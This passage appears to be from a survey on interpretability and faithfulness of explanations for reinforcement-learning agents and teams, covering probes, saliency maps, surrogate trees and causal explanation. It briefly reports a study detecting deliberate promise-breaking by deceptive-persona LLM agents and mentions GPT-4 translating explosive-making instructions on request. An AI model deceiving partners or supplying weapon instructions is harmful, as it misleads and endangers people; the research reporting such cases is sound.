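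Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the computation behind such plans in another DRC agent. They inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that store planned movements. In a channel for pushing a box to the right, for example, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The plan develops roughly as follows:

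1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path that runs into them and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

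Further channels read the agent's next move from the finished plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. In one level, they made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. When they removed the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

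Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the agent's next move by editing the channels. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movement, channel edits succeeded in 53.2% of cases and probe-based edits in 20.7%. They attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight probes give to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict behaviour well without isolating the activations that produce it.

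An account at this level can correct a natural explanation of the agent's behaviour. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect first, not because it compares route lengths, as one might suppose from a training reward that penalises every step. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each was two squares short of completion, the agent took the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, the agent took the shorter.

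The explanation also led to a partial fix. The agent was trained on 10 × 10 boards and failed on a family of zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. On large boards, the plan's activations faded as the path grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25. Larger multipliers could make the plan chaotic.

Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the agent switches between boxes partway through a plan, or why a small change to an apparently irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes the chosen route. They also found no clear meaning for 21 channels. But they found the main mechanisms in four other networks of the same design that they trained separately, so these mechanisms are not specific to one training run.

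Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case because the agent sees the whole board, the game has no randomness, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different architecture and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but the detailed circuit account covers only DRC agents in Sokoban, and neither study includes a teammate.

### Inside cooperating agents

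A network in a team may need to represent its teammates as well as the task. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations in a recurrent agent trained on Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and serve soup. They trained the agent with partners that worked at different speeds on the two tasks. The agent could not observe these speeds directly, but it could choose which task its partner worked on.

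Linear probes could recover the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, they did no better than a probe trained on random data, but they improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. The information was much weaker in agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign tasks, weaker even than in agents that had trained with only one partner. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one with the opposite strengths, the agent's memory shifted towards the pattern typical of the new partner, and the agent reassigned the work.

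Mon-Williams and colleagues did not edit the memory, so their experiments do not show that the agent relied on the information their probes found. They propose transplanting the memory from one episode into another with the same partner. If the agent then adapted faster, that would be evidence that the memory contains a usable model of the partner. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly probes driving policies for the vehicle's plan and its predictions about surrounding traffic.

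Probes can also decode messages that agents have learned to send. *CoLA* (2026) studies two robot arms that exchange lists of numbers. In a task with a tray, probes identified the colour of a box from one arm's messages in 73.3% of episodes. They scored 33.3%, the same as guessing, on a control model whose communication channel was cut during training. In a handover task, probes recovered the object's position almost perfectly, but they did just as well on an untrained network. The arm held the object rigidly, so the object's position could be inferred from the arm's. The probe therefore couldn't show that training had taught the arms to communicate it.

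Another approach is to design the network so that its decisions pass through concepts that people can inspect. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an expert supplies the concepts and can correct the network's estimates of them while it runs. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) edits such concepts to test whether agents have learned to coordinate and which information about teammates they depend on. The edits also help expose lazy agents, which leave the work to others.

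Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, let the network learn the concepts itself. They labelled each concept by the part of the observation it contributed most to reconstructing, such as a particular enemy or teammate. They then forced individual concepts on or off in a three-agent StarCraft team that won every game without intervention. Forcing off the concept for the agent's own state or for the third enemy reduced the win rate to 0, and forcing off the one for movement direction reduced it to 0.10.

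The two concepts for monitoring teammates mattered little, with win rates between 0.80 and 0.90. These results do not establish that the agents ignored one another, because each setting covered only ten games and the win rates reflect just one or two losses. Information about teammates could also have reached an agent through a shared context that combines all agents' concepts and affects how much weight each concept gets.

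Some work also examines the activations of interacting language-model agents. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) studies agents that promise to cooperate in a game that sometimes reverses their moves at random, so they can break a promise deliberately or by accident. In 1,261 rounds in which agents with a deceptive persona promised to cooperate, a classifier trained on the activations separated the two cases with a perfect score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier that saw only the message text scored 0.65. The result suggests that activations can contain information missing from the messages, but the perfect score rests on few examples, since only 25 of the rounds were accidents.

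Using a sparse autoencoder to study a team of agents does not always produce a mechanistic explanation. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the autoencoder's features come from a separate language model that reads transcripts of agents playing the strategy game Diplomacy. These features can help researchers find patterns in what the agents wrote and did, but they don't describe how the agents' own networks produced that behavior.

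Poupart and colleagues argue that researchers should make more use of methods that work on networks after training. These methods need no change to the architecture, whereas networks designed to be interpretable can be hard to scale to several agents and often perform worse. However, Sun and colleagues report that their interpretable, concept-based agents matched or outperformed standard ones in StarCraft. The case for post-training methods is stronger for existing teams, since redesigning them would mean retraining them.

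Much of what Poupart and colleagues suggest for teams remains a proposal. They suggest steering a swarm to make it more cooperative or to spread its goals among the agents. To find agents with similar roles, they suggest using sparse autoencoders or analyzing the network that combines the agents' values during training. They also propose interventions to study how agents interpret learned messages, and circuit discovery to separate the policy from the critic when the two share a network. Their paper contains no experiments, and they acknowledge that such methods can produce convincing illusions and that there is no ground truth to check the results against.

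### Does understanding every network explain the team?

If researchers fully understood every network in a team, it seems they could explain the team's behaviour, because that behaviour depends only on the networks, the environment and chance.

The objection is that coordination arises from the interaction between agents. Each agent's action changes what the others observe, and their responses change what it observes next, so the same network may behave differently with other teammates. In Overcooked, an agent with fixed weights assigned different tasks to different partners. In the parcel task, the same carrier would always succeed with a scout that names the open door and always fail with one that names the closed door, and the carrier's network doesn't determine which kind of scout it is paired with.

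However, understanding a network means knowing how it responds to any input, including the inputs that an unfamiliar teammate would produce. The carrier uses the same rule with both scouts. The team's success rate with either scout follows from that rule, the scout's own rule and how the doors work. The objection therefore shows that explaining each network separately isn't enough, because we also have to work out what they do together, but it doesn't show that the team's behaviour depends on anything beyond the networks and the environment.

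In practice, that step is hard because explanations of individual networks are incomplete. Even in Sokoban, small changes to a level can alter the agent's route in ways that researchers can't yet explain, and new teammates can put an agent in situations where nobody has tested the explanation. Small errors also add up. If an explanation predicts each action correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly predicts every action of five agents over 20 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

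Some questions about a team also concern how its policies fit together. In the experiment by Lowe and colleagues, the speaker always sent the same message and the listener ignored it. Each followed a simple rule, but only the two rules together explain why the pair stayed stuck. Explaining why a team settled on one arrangement requires looking at its training. *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (2026) measured which roles in a team pay attention to which others and found that the pattern only partly matched theory. Repeating the analysis with five training runs showed that some patterns seen in fewer runs were artefacts.

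Researchers could study the loop directly by treating all the networks and the environment as one computation. In the parcel task, they could run an episode with the right door open, replace the scout's activations with ones copied from an episode with the left door open, and trace the effect through the scout's report to the carrier's activations and move. The concept edits by Sun and colleagues come close to this, since they change variables inside the agents and measure the result for the team. But Sun and colleagues report only the win rate for each edit, so readers cannot tell how the change spread from one agent to another.

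## Faithfulness of an explanation to the policy

Causal and mechanistic explanations can be convincing but wrong about the policy. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is true of the policy it describes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it for a single decision, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents a model's behaviour for a particular input.

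The scout's policy causes it to name the wrong door one time in ten. Suppose someone instead blames the failed delivery on the scout's poor view of the doors. This explanation is plausible, since poor sight often leads to wrong reports, but it is unfaithful to the policy. An engineer who believed it would replace the camera, and the scout would keep making errors at the same rate.

Simplicity doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The explanation "the scout always names the open door" is simpler than the truth but false. A complete printout of the scout's weights would be entirely faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the scout's next word.

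User satisfaction is easier to measure than faithfulness, so researchers sometimes rely on it alone. In *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of a StarCraft team with and without explanations. Participants rated the explanations for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction, and overall agreement was 86.67% in one scenario and 83.33% in a harder one. Viewers can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they cannot tell from a video whether it accurately describes the networks, and the same limit applies to studies of users' trust.

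### Surrogates that agree on most actions

Many methods explain a network by training a surrogate, a simpler policy that imitates it and that people can read. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of states in which the two policies choose the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)].

Here π is the network, π̂ is the surrogate, S is the set of test states, and the term in the sum is 1 when the network's and surrogate's actions match and 0 otherwise. *ReShap* (2026), a method for agents with many possible actions, uses this definition.

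A surrogate can have high overall fidelity and still mispredict the decisions that lead to failures. Suppose a network makes 100 decisions, five of which lead to failures, and a surrogate predicts the other 95 correctly but gets those five wrong. Its fidelity is 95%, but it is wrong every time someone uses it to explain a failure. In the parcel task, the rule that the scout always names the open door likewise matches the scout's report in 90% of episodes but is wrong in every failed delivery.

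In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) proved that ranking policies by their agreement with the expert can even put them in reverse order of quality. Their example amounts to a corridor with the agent in the middle. With 20 squares on each side, a side exit one square before the left end leads to a reward of 63, and the right end gives slightly less. The expert policy walks left and takes the exit.

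| Policy | Agreement with the expert in the 21 squares it visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 20 of 21, or 95% | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 21, or 5% | just under 63 |

The policy that always goes left disagrees with the expert only at the exit, which it misses, so it earns no reward. Reward is no better than agreement as a measure of faithfulness, because the policy that always goes right earns almost as much as the expert but describes the expert's behaviour very badly. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) reports both how closely written rules match recorded decisions and how much reward they lead to.

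Fidelity also depends on the states tested. *xSRL* (2024), a method for explaining agents in safety-critical tasks, matched one agent's actions only 42.8% of the time when an adversary was interfering with the agent. Investigators are most likely to need an explanation in unusual conditions like these.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's observation that highlights the parts with the most influence on its decision. One way to make such a map is to cover a small patch of the image, run the network again and record how much its output changes. For an agent that gives each action a value q, the saliency of a patch is

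S = q(I) − q(I′),

where I is the original image, I′ is the image with the patch covered, and q is the value of the action the agent originally chose. Other methods blur the patch or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

Saliency maps became a popular way to explain agents that play Atari games. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that used the maps as evidence. Only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims based on saliency maps on deep networks, using versions of two Atari games whose state they could change directly.

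In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A common claim is that agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim at it, and the saliency map highlighted the tunnel. The researchers then moved the bricks sideways. If the network recognised tunnels, the highlight should have followed, but it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. This is good evidence against reading the highlight as a sign of aiming. It doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels, because the researchers measured the map and not where the ball went.

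The other game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score, so Atrey and colleagues froze it, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score stayed about equally salient. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The maps also seemed to highlight nearby enemies, but when the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation between distance and saliency was never stronger than 0.063 in either direction. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them.

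Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five saliency-map methods on agents for four Atari games. They first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A faithful map should change a lot, because the randomised network no longer makes the same decisions for the same reasons. Most methods passed this test, but maps from Noise Sensitivity, which blurs patches of the image and measures the change in all the outputs, changed little when the output layer was random. Measuring the change in only the chosen action's output largely fixed this.

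The researchers then hid the whole image and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If a saliency map is right, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. The results depended heavily on how the pixels were hidden. One test hid them with random noise and measured the advantage, which is how much better the chosen action is than the agent's average. On this test, randomly generated maps narrowly beat all the methods in two games, by 0.40 to 0.38 in Frostbite and 0.89 to 0.87 in Space Invaders. With black pixels, a method called SARFA scored 1.22 in Frostbite and the random maps scored 0.16. A version of SARFA that used noise to make its maps raised its score on the noise test from 0.20 to 0.73, but did about as badly as random maps on the black test. Each version therefore seems to measure the network's response to one kind of disturbance more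 than the general importance of a pixel.

More recent work has tied saliency more closely to behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and compared agents trained with different algorithms. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with two of the algorithms and about 20% in agents trained with two others. When the bricks were recoloured, the first group lost nearly all its reward at some points in training, while the second was almost unaffected. Changing the colour of the score display or the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on either group.

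In a modified version of Pong, a second ball moved without affecting the reward. The saliency maps showed that agents responded to this ball, and in 100 controlled trials per agent, they sometimes moved toward it. Three other saliency methods gave the same overall pattern. These experiments show that saliency summed over whole objects and many images can reveal what a policy depends on. They are much weaker evidence for what one highlighted patch means in a single decision. The method also requires researchers to choose and label the objects beforehand.

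### Decision trees for one agent and for a team

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, that ends in an action. Bastani and colleagues designed a method called VIPER to turn a trained network into such a tree:

1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the network instead.
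2. Label each state with the action the network would take there.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones and draw a new training set from them, choosing more often the states where a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a new tree, repeat the process and keep the best tree.

The first step matters because a tree makes mistakes that the network would not, and needs examples of how to recover from them. In the third step, the weight of a state is

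w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

the difference between the expected reward from following the network and the expected reward from the worst action. In the corridor, this gives extra weight to the square with the exit.

In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that won every point, as the network did. A standard imitation method without VIPER's weighting needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. A three-node tree could keep a pole upright on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

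Even the smaller Pong tree is too large to understand at a glance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always trace the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a program could check for safety, so they judged them mainly by reward, size and ease of verification. A tree can do well on these measures and still misrepresent the original network. For a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail in this case, so anyone using the tree to diagnose it would have wrongly concluded that it had this fault.

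The weights do not solve the problem of the five missed failures either. They depend on the network's estimates of future reward, and a network may fail because it underestimates a danger. VIPER would then give too little weight to the states where the network goes wrong. A tree that avoided the network's failures would also earn more reward but could not explain them.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams. The paper's simpler method, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree while its teammates still use their networks. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do. It also drops training examples in which too few of the trees would choose the right action, since one agent's correct action may be useless if its teammates choose wrong ones.

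They tested both methods on networks trained with the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues, in three simple simulated worlds. In one, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which is real. In another, three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding. In the third, two predators chase two prey. The trees had at most six levels. When one agent used its MAVIPER tree and the rest kept their networks, the team averaged more than 75% of its original performance in every world.

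The benefit of training trees together was clearest when whole teams used them. Against a range of adversaries, defenders with four-level trees succeeded 33% of the time with IVIPER and 77% with MAVIPER. Each MAVIPER defender relied mostly on information about a different target, while both IVIPER defenders relied mostly on information about the real target. Both sets of trees came from the same networks, so they cannot both accurately show which information the networks used.

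Milani and colleagues intended the trees to replace the networks, so they measured how well the trees perform rather than how closely they match the networks. A team of trees can perform well even if its members behave very differently from the networks. Suppose the two robots' trees formed the reversed pair, in which the scout names the closed door and the carrier avoids the door named. They would outperform the original team, although the carrier's tree does the opposite of its network after every report. Replacing only one network with its tree would reveal the mismatch, because the success rate would fall to 0 with the scout's tree and to 10% with the carrier's. Success with a single replacement is therefore better evidence that a tree fits the original team than success with all the trees together.

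### Explanations of behaviour over time

A local explanation describes how a policy behaves around one observation. LIME changes or hides parts of the observation, records the network's outputs and fits a simple model to them, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. It is model-agnostic, meaning it needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025) apply local, model-agnostic techniques to teams over time. Their framework, PEIM, shows each agent's recent decisions and the features that influenced them. On trained StarCraft teams, it helped them identify individual habits, such as fleeing and choosing targets, and joint ones, such as grouping together and firing at the same enemy. Shawon and colleagues say these patterns align the agents' decisions with human reasoning, which is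 evidence that the explanations are plausible. Testing whether PEIM's explanation for firing at the same enemy is also faithful would require changing the features it marks as influential and seeing whether the agents change targets.

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) explains a team's behavior by the sequences of actions that recur in its episodes. It uses 1,000 recorded episodes from each of four tasks, two in StarCraft and two in a physics simulator. A memory network groups similar events and episodes, then averages the actions within each time interval. Another procedure keeps only actions that at least two agents take in the same interval and merges repeats. For a battle between two groups of four tanks, the resulting script was to retreat, spread out to the north and south, retreat again, advance, and then fire at the four enemies one after another.

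To test the script, Wai and colleagues had the tanks follow it in ten runs of 1,000 episodes each. They then removed or changed parts of it.

| Strategy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original trained team | 93.7% |
| MEASE script | 93.2% |
| Direction of spreading changed | 88.1% |
| Later retreat also disrupted | 69.9% |
| No spreading | 19.8% |

The script clearly contains an effective strategy, and spreading out is essential to it. But the table doesn't show that the trained team would lose without spreading out, because its networks, unlike the script, could respond to the new situation. Similar win rates also don't mean that the team and the script lose the same battles.

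The script lists actions by time and leaves out what the agents observe, so it cannot explain why the tanks retreat or what would make them advance earlier. It can win in this scenario partly because the battle varies little between episodes. The tasks in the physics simulator vary much more, but the published win rates cover only StarCraft. Wai and colleagues also asked 31 people to rate the explanations, and the median scores for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5.

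### Testing an explanation against the original policy

Performance and user ratings leave open whether an explanation is true of the original networks. Four tests address this more directly.

| Test | Example in the parcel task | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Does a predicted intervention come true? | If the carrier follows the report, changing the report should change its move | Predictions from saliency maps failed in the experiments by Atrey and colleagues; those by Beylier and colleagues succeeded for whole objects |
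| Does the explanation reveal a planted defect? | Train a scout to report wrongly whenever a lamp is on, and check whether the explanation identifies the lamp | An earlier study cited by Huber and colleagues asked people to spot overfitted agents from saliency maps |
| Does it change when the weights are random? | Scramble the scout's network and explain it again | Most of the five saliency methods passed; Noise Sensitivity did poorly on the output layer |
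| Does it help people predict the agent? | Show someone the explanation and ask where the carrier will go next | Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations improved predictions in StarCraft II |

The experiments with VIPER, MAVIPER and MEASE included none of these tests on the original networks, nor do the results that Shawon and colleagues highlight for PEIM. The trees and scripts would easily pass the random-weights test because they are built from the network's actions and would change when those actions did. The test is more useful for saliency maps, which can look convincing just because they trace the edges of objects in the image. Planted defects and predicted interventions would be much harder tests for all four methods. In a team, researchers can also plant a failure in one agent and check whether a method identifies that agent.

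A prediction test shows whether people understand a network only if they have to predict what that network will do. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning studied a decision tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action the tree would choose. The tree also outperformed the network it came from, so correct answers would show that people could read the tree, not that they understood the network.

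In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), an evaluator turns each explanation into hypotheses about what the model will do, then tests them on the original model in edited states that the explanation did not cover. The paper's benchmark has 41 scenarios, which include questions about why the model acted, what it would do after a change and what it plans to do. Because the tests depend on what each explanation claims, an explanation that makes only a few obvious claims can score well, so the benchmark scores informativeness separately.

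Another common test, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove the features or time steps that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much the agent's performance falls. A larger fall counts as higher fidelity. However, removing part of an image can produce a picture unlike anything in training, so the agent may fail because the picture is unfamiliar and not because it needed the removed information.

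Shanklin and colleagues prove that several standard measures of faithfulness can disagree, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall in the network's output when only the features named in the explanation remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when those features are removed, so higher is better.

Suppose a different scout has two cameras and a microphone. It gives the word "right" a probability of 0.5 without any evidence, adds 0.3 if at least one camera shows the right door open, and adds 0.1 if the microphone picks up a draught from that door. With all three sensors, the probability is 0.9.

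| Explanation | Probability with only this sensor | Sufficiency | Probability without this sensor | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First camera | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Microphone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Sufficiency ranks the first camera above the microphone because that camera nearly accounts for the report by itself. Comprehensiveness ranks the microphone higher because removing the first camera changes little while the second is still available. Both measures are valid, so someone deciding which sensor to repair first would need to know whether what a sensor can do alone matters more than what is lost without it.

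Shanklin and colleagues argue that choosing a measure means deciding what the explanation claims, which comparisons bear on that claim and how to combine the results. The same choices apply to the surrogate that was right 95 times in 100. That score weights all decisions equally, which is reasonable for describing the network's usual behaviour. Judging the surrogate as an explanation of failures would require scoring the five decisions that led to them separately from the rest, and it gets all five wrong.

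## Justifying an agent's decision

A faithful explanation can show that the carrier went left in the failed delivery because it received the message "left" and its policy sends it to the door named in the message. Justifying a decision is a separate task, which requires showing that the decision was good given the agent's information and a stated standard.

The carrier's decision meets an obvious standard, which is to take the action most likely to deliver the parcel. Each door was equally likely to be open, and the scout names the open door 9 times in 10, so after the report "left",

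P(left door open | "left") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Going left therefore had a 0.9 chance of success, going right had 0.1, and waiting had none. The carrier was justified in going left, although it failed. If it had gone right after hearing "left", it would have delivered the parcel in this episode, but only by ignoring good evidence.

### Causes, reasons and rationalizations

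Researchers disagree about how closely justification is tied to explanation. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how the agent made it. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which discusses decision-makers' legal duty to give reasons, treats explanation as part of justification. The probability of 0.9 is enough to justify the carrier's move on the first view, but on the second, someone also has to show that the report led the carrier to go left.

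The word "reason" adds to the confusion because it can mean a cause or something that favours an action. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez. John learns that Peter has betrayed him and punches Peter. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, while the betrayal itself motivates him. Neither shows whether John had a normative reason, meaning one that really counts in favour of punching Peter.

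A rationalization is a story made up after a decision, and it may give neither the decision's causes nor good reasons for it. *Rationalization* (2017) proposes generating such stories by training a network on human language paired with an agent's states and actions. The network translates new states and actions into what a person controlling the agent would probably say. According to the paper, these explanations should be easier for non-experts to follow and should increase their trust, but they need not reflect the agent's real decision process.

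| | Scout says "left" | Carrier goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A random draw above 0.9 | The report "left" |
| Reason in favour | None | The report is right 9 times in 10 |
| Possible rationalization | "The left door looked open" | "The left door was closer" |

The scout's error has a complete causal explanation, even though no reason supported it. A plausible story about how the doors looked would hide that lack of justification. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that people can offer seemingly rational grounds for unjustifiable decisions to discourage others from contesting them.

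### From explanation to justification

Someone who wants to justify a decision by explaining it needs an argument like this:

1. The explanation names the real causes of the decision.
2. Those causes are reasons for the decision.
3. The reasons were good enough by a stated standard.

If all three claims are true, the decision was justified. Each of them can be challenged.

**Real causes.** Researchers test explanations against the original policy because an explanation can be unfaithful. The real causes of a decision matter even when the decision is good, because they also affect what the agent does in other situations. Suppose a different carrier ignores the scout's report and always goes left. When the scout says "left", this carrier makes the same move as the first carrier, with the same 0.9 chance of success. When the scout says "right", it still goes left, and its chance falls to 0.1.

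Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a similar difference between two donors to Doctors Without Borders. One gives because people are dying, and the other because most of the doctors have brown eyes. Both do the right thing, but only the first responds to the situation in the right way. We may therefore be able to justify a single action without knowing its real causes, but we need to know them to decide whether to rely on the same policy again.

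**Causes as reasons.** It is unclear whether a neural network acts for reasons. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test that doesn't require finding beliefs or desires inside the network. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

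An observer can guarantee an outcome for a trained agent and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues applied this idea to earlier experiments with deep reinforcement learning agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Two agents would both have seemed to be after the coin on ordinary levels, but they behaved differently when experimenters put a coin directly in front of them. The agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. The other agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end.

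The test works only if the agent can respond to the guarantee. The carrier's only input is the report, so it would go left even if the parcel were certain to arrive. Retraining the carrier with delivery guaranteed would reveal more about the training process than about the finished policy.

The test can also give a strange answer. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that the test, applied naively, implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. It seems more likely that GPT-4 refused because the added sentence made the request look more suspicious.

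However, justification does not require intention. The report caused the carrier to go left and was also good evidence that the left door was open, so it is a reason in the sense the argument requires.

The natural standard for judging a reinforcement learning agent's decision is its reward, but the reward may be wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem called "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it should bake a cake for three people or kill them. It can ask a companion, and in one of the possible states the answer is that killing earns a reward of 3. The best policy in that state includes killing the three people, which would also count as morally right if the reward is supposed to represent morality.

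Knoks and Slavkovik add that a single number is a poor substitute for reasons because it combines different kinds of consideration. Smoking a cigarette, for example, can be pleasant and bad for one's health, but a reward adds the two together. They also note that the only justification an agent trained on human feedback can offer is that it maximised the reward, which is uninformative.

The standard for justifying a decision should be stated separately from the reward. For example, the designers of the parcel team could require the carrier to wait unless it has at least a 95% chance of choosing the open door. By this standard, the carrier should have waited after hearing "left", even though going left had the highest expected reward. The strength of such a justification depends on whether the standard is right, which cannot be determined by examining the policy.

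### Explaining a driving decision by simulating alternatives

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) reports that people tend to explain a self-driving car's actions by their purpose. An explanation of this kind, such as "it changed lanes to arrive sooner", is closer to a justification than a list of causes is, because it names a benefit of the action.

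Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a method called CEMA that gives explanations both by goals and by what other drivers did. It needs a model that can simulate the traffic, but no hand-drawn causal graph. To explain one car's decision, it takes the following steps:

1. It rolls the traffic back to a moment before the decision.
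2. It simulates 100 ways the traffic could have continued, with random variation in where the other vehicles go and how they get there.
3. For each simulation, it records what the other vehicles did, whether the car made the decision in question, and how the car scored on each part of its reward.
4. It ranks the parts of the reward and the other vehicles' actions by how strongly they go together with the decision.

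The reward has separate components for travel time, collisions, reaching the destination, and acceleration forwards and sideways. For each component k, CEMA computes

Δₖ = mean(rₖ | y = 1) − mean(rₖ | y = 0),

where y is 1 in simulations where the car made the decision and 0 in the others. The component with the largest difference, positive or negative, comes first in the explanation.

For the other drivers, CEMA describes each vehicle by yes-or-no features, such as whether it brakes, stops or is slower than the car. It then fits a logistic regression, a simple model that predicts the decision from these features:

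log [P(y = 1) / P(y = 0)] = b + Σ wⱼfⱼ.

A feature fⱼ with a large weight wⱼ is a good predictor of the decision and ranks high as a cause. CEMA fits separate models to events before the decision and to events during and after it, because the same action can have opposite effects at different times. To explain a decision in terms of other drivers' actions, CEMA rolls back further, erasing the car's previous action as well.

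Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated driving scenarios.

| What the car did | CEMA's explanation |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes after another vehicle cut in front of it and slowed down | Changing lanes saves time because the other vehicle is slower and is braking to turn right |
| Turned right at a junction without stopping to give way | Stopping would take longer, and there would be no collision because the other vehicle had stopped to turn left |
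| Entered a roundabout without stopping as another vehicle prepared to leave it | Stopping would take longer and was not needed to avoid a collision |
| Merged onto a main road in front of another vehicle | Giving way would take longer, and merging was safe because the other vehicle was stopping |

The explanations agreed with those of experts who had developed the car's driving software. In a larger version of the lane-change scenario, with 20 vehicles and 180 features, CEMA still found the same main causes, although most of the vehicles had no influence on the car. It also found them with far fewer than 100 simulations, and the weights changed little when the predictions of other drivers' behaviour became much less accurate.

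To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, the researchers showed animations of the scenarios to 54 people, who wrote 408 explanations of the car's behaviour. The researchers removed empty answers and selected 25 high-quality explanations for each scenario. Another 200 people then rated these and CEMA's explanations, mixed together, from 1 to 5. On average, CEMA's were rated at least as highly as the human ones, and significantly higher when nothing marked them as CEMA's. This is a demanding comparison because it included only good human explanations.

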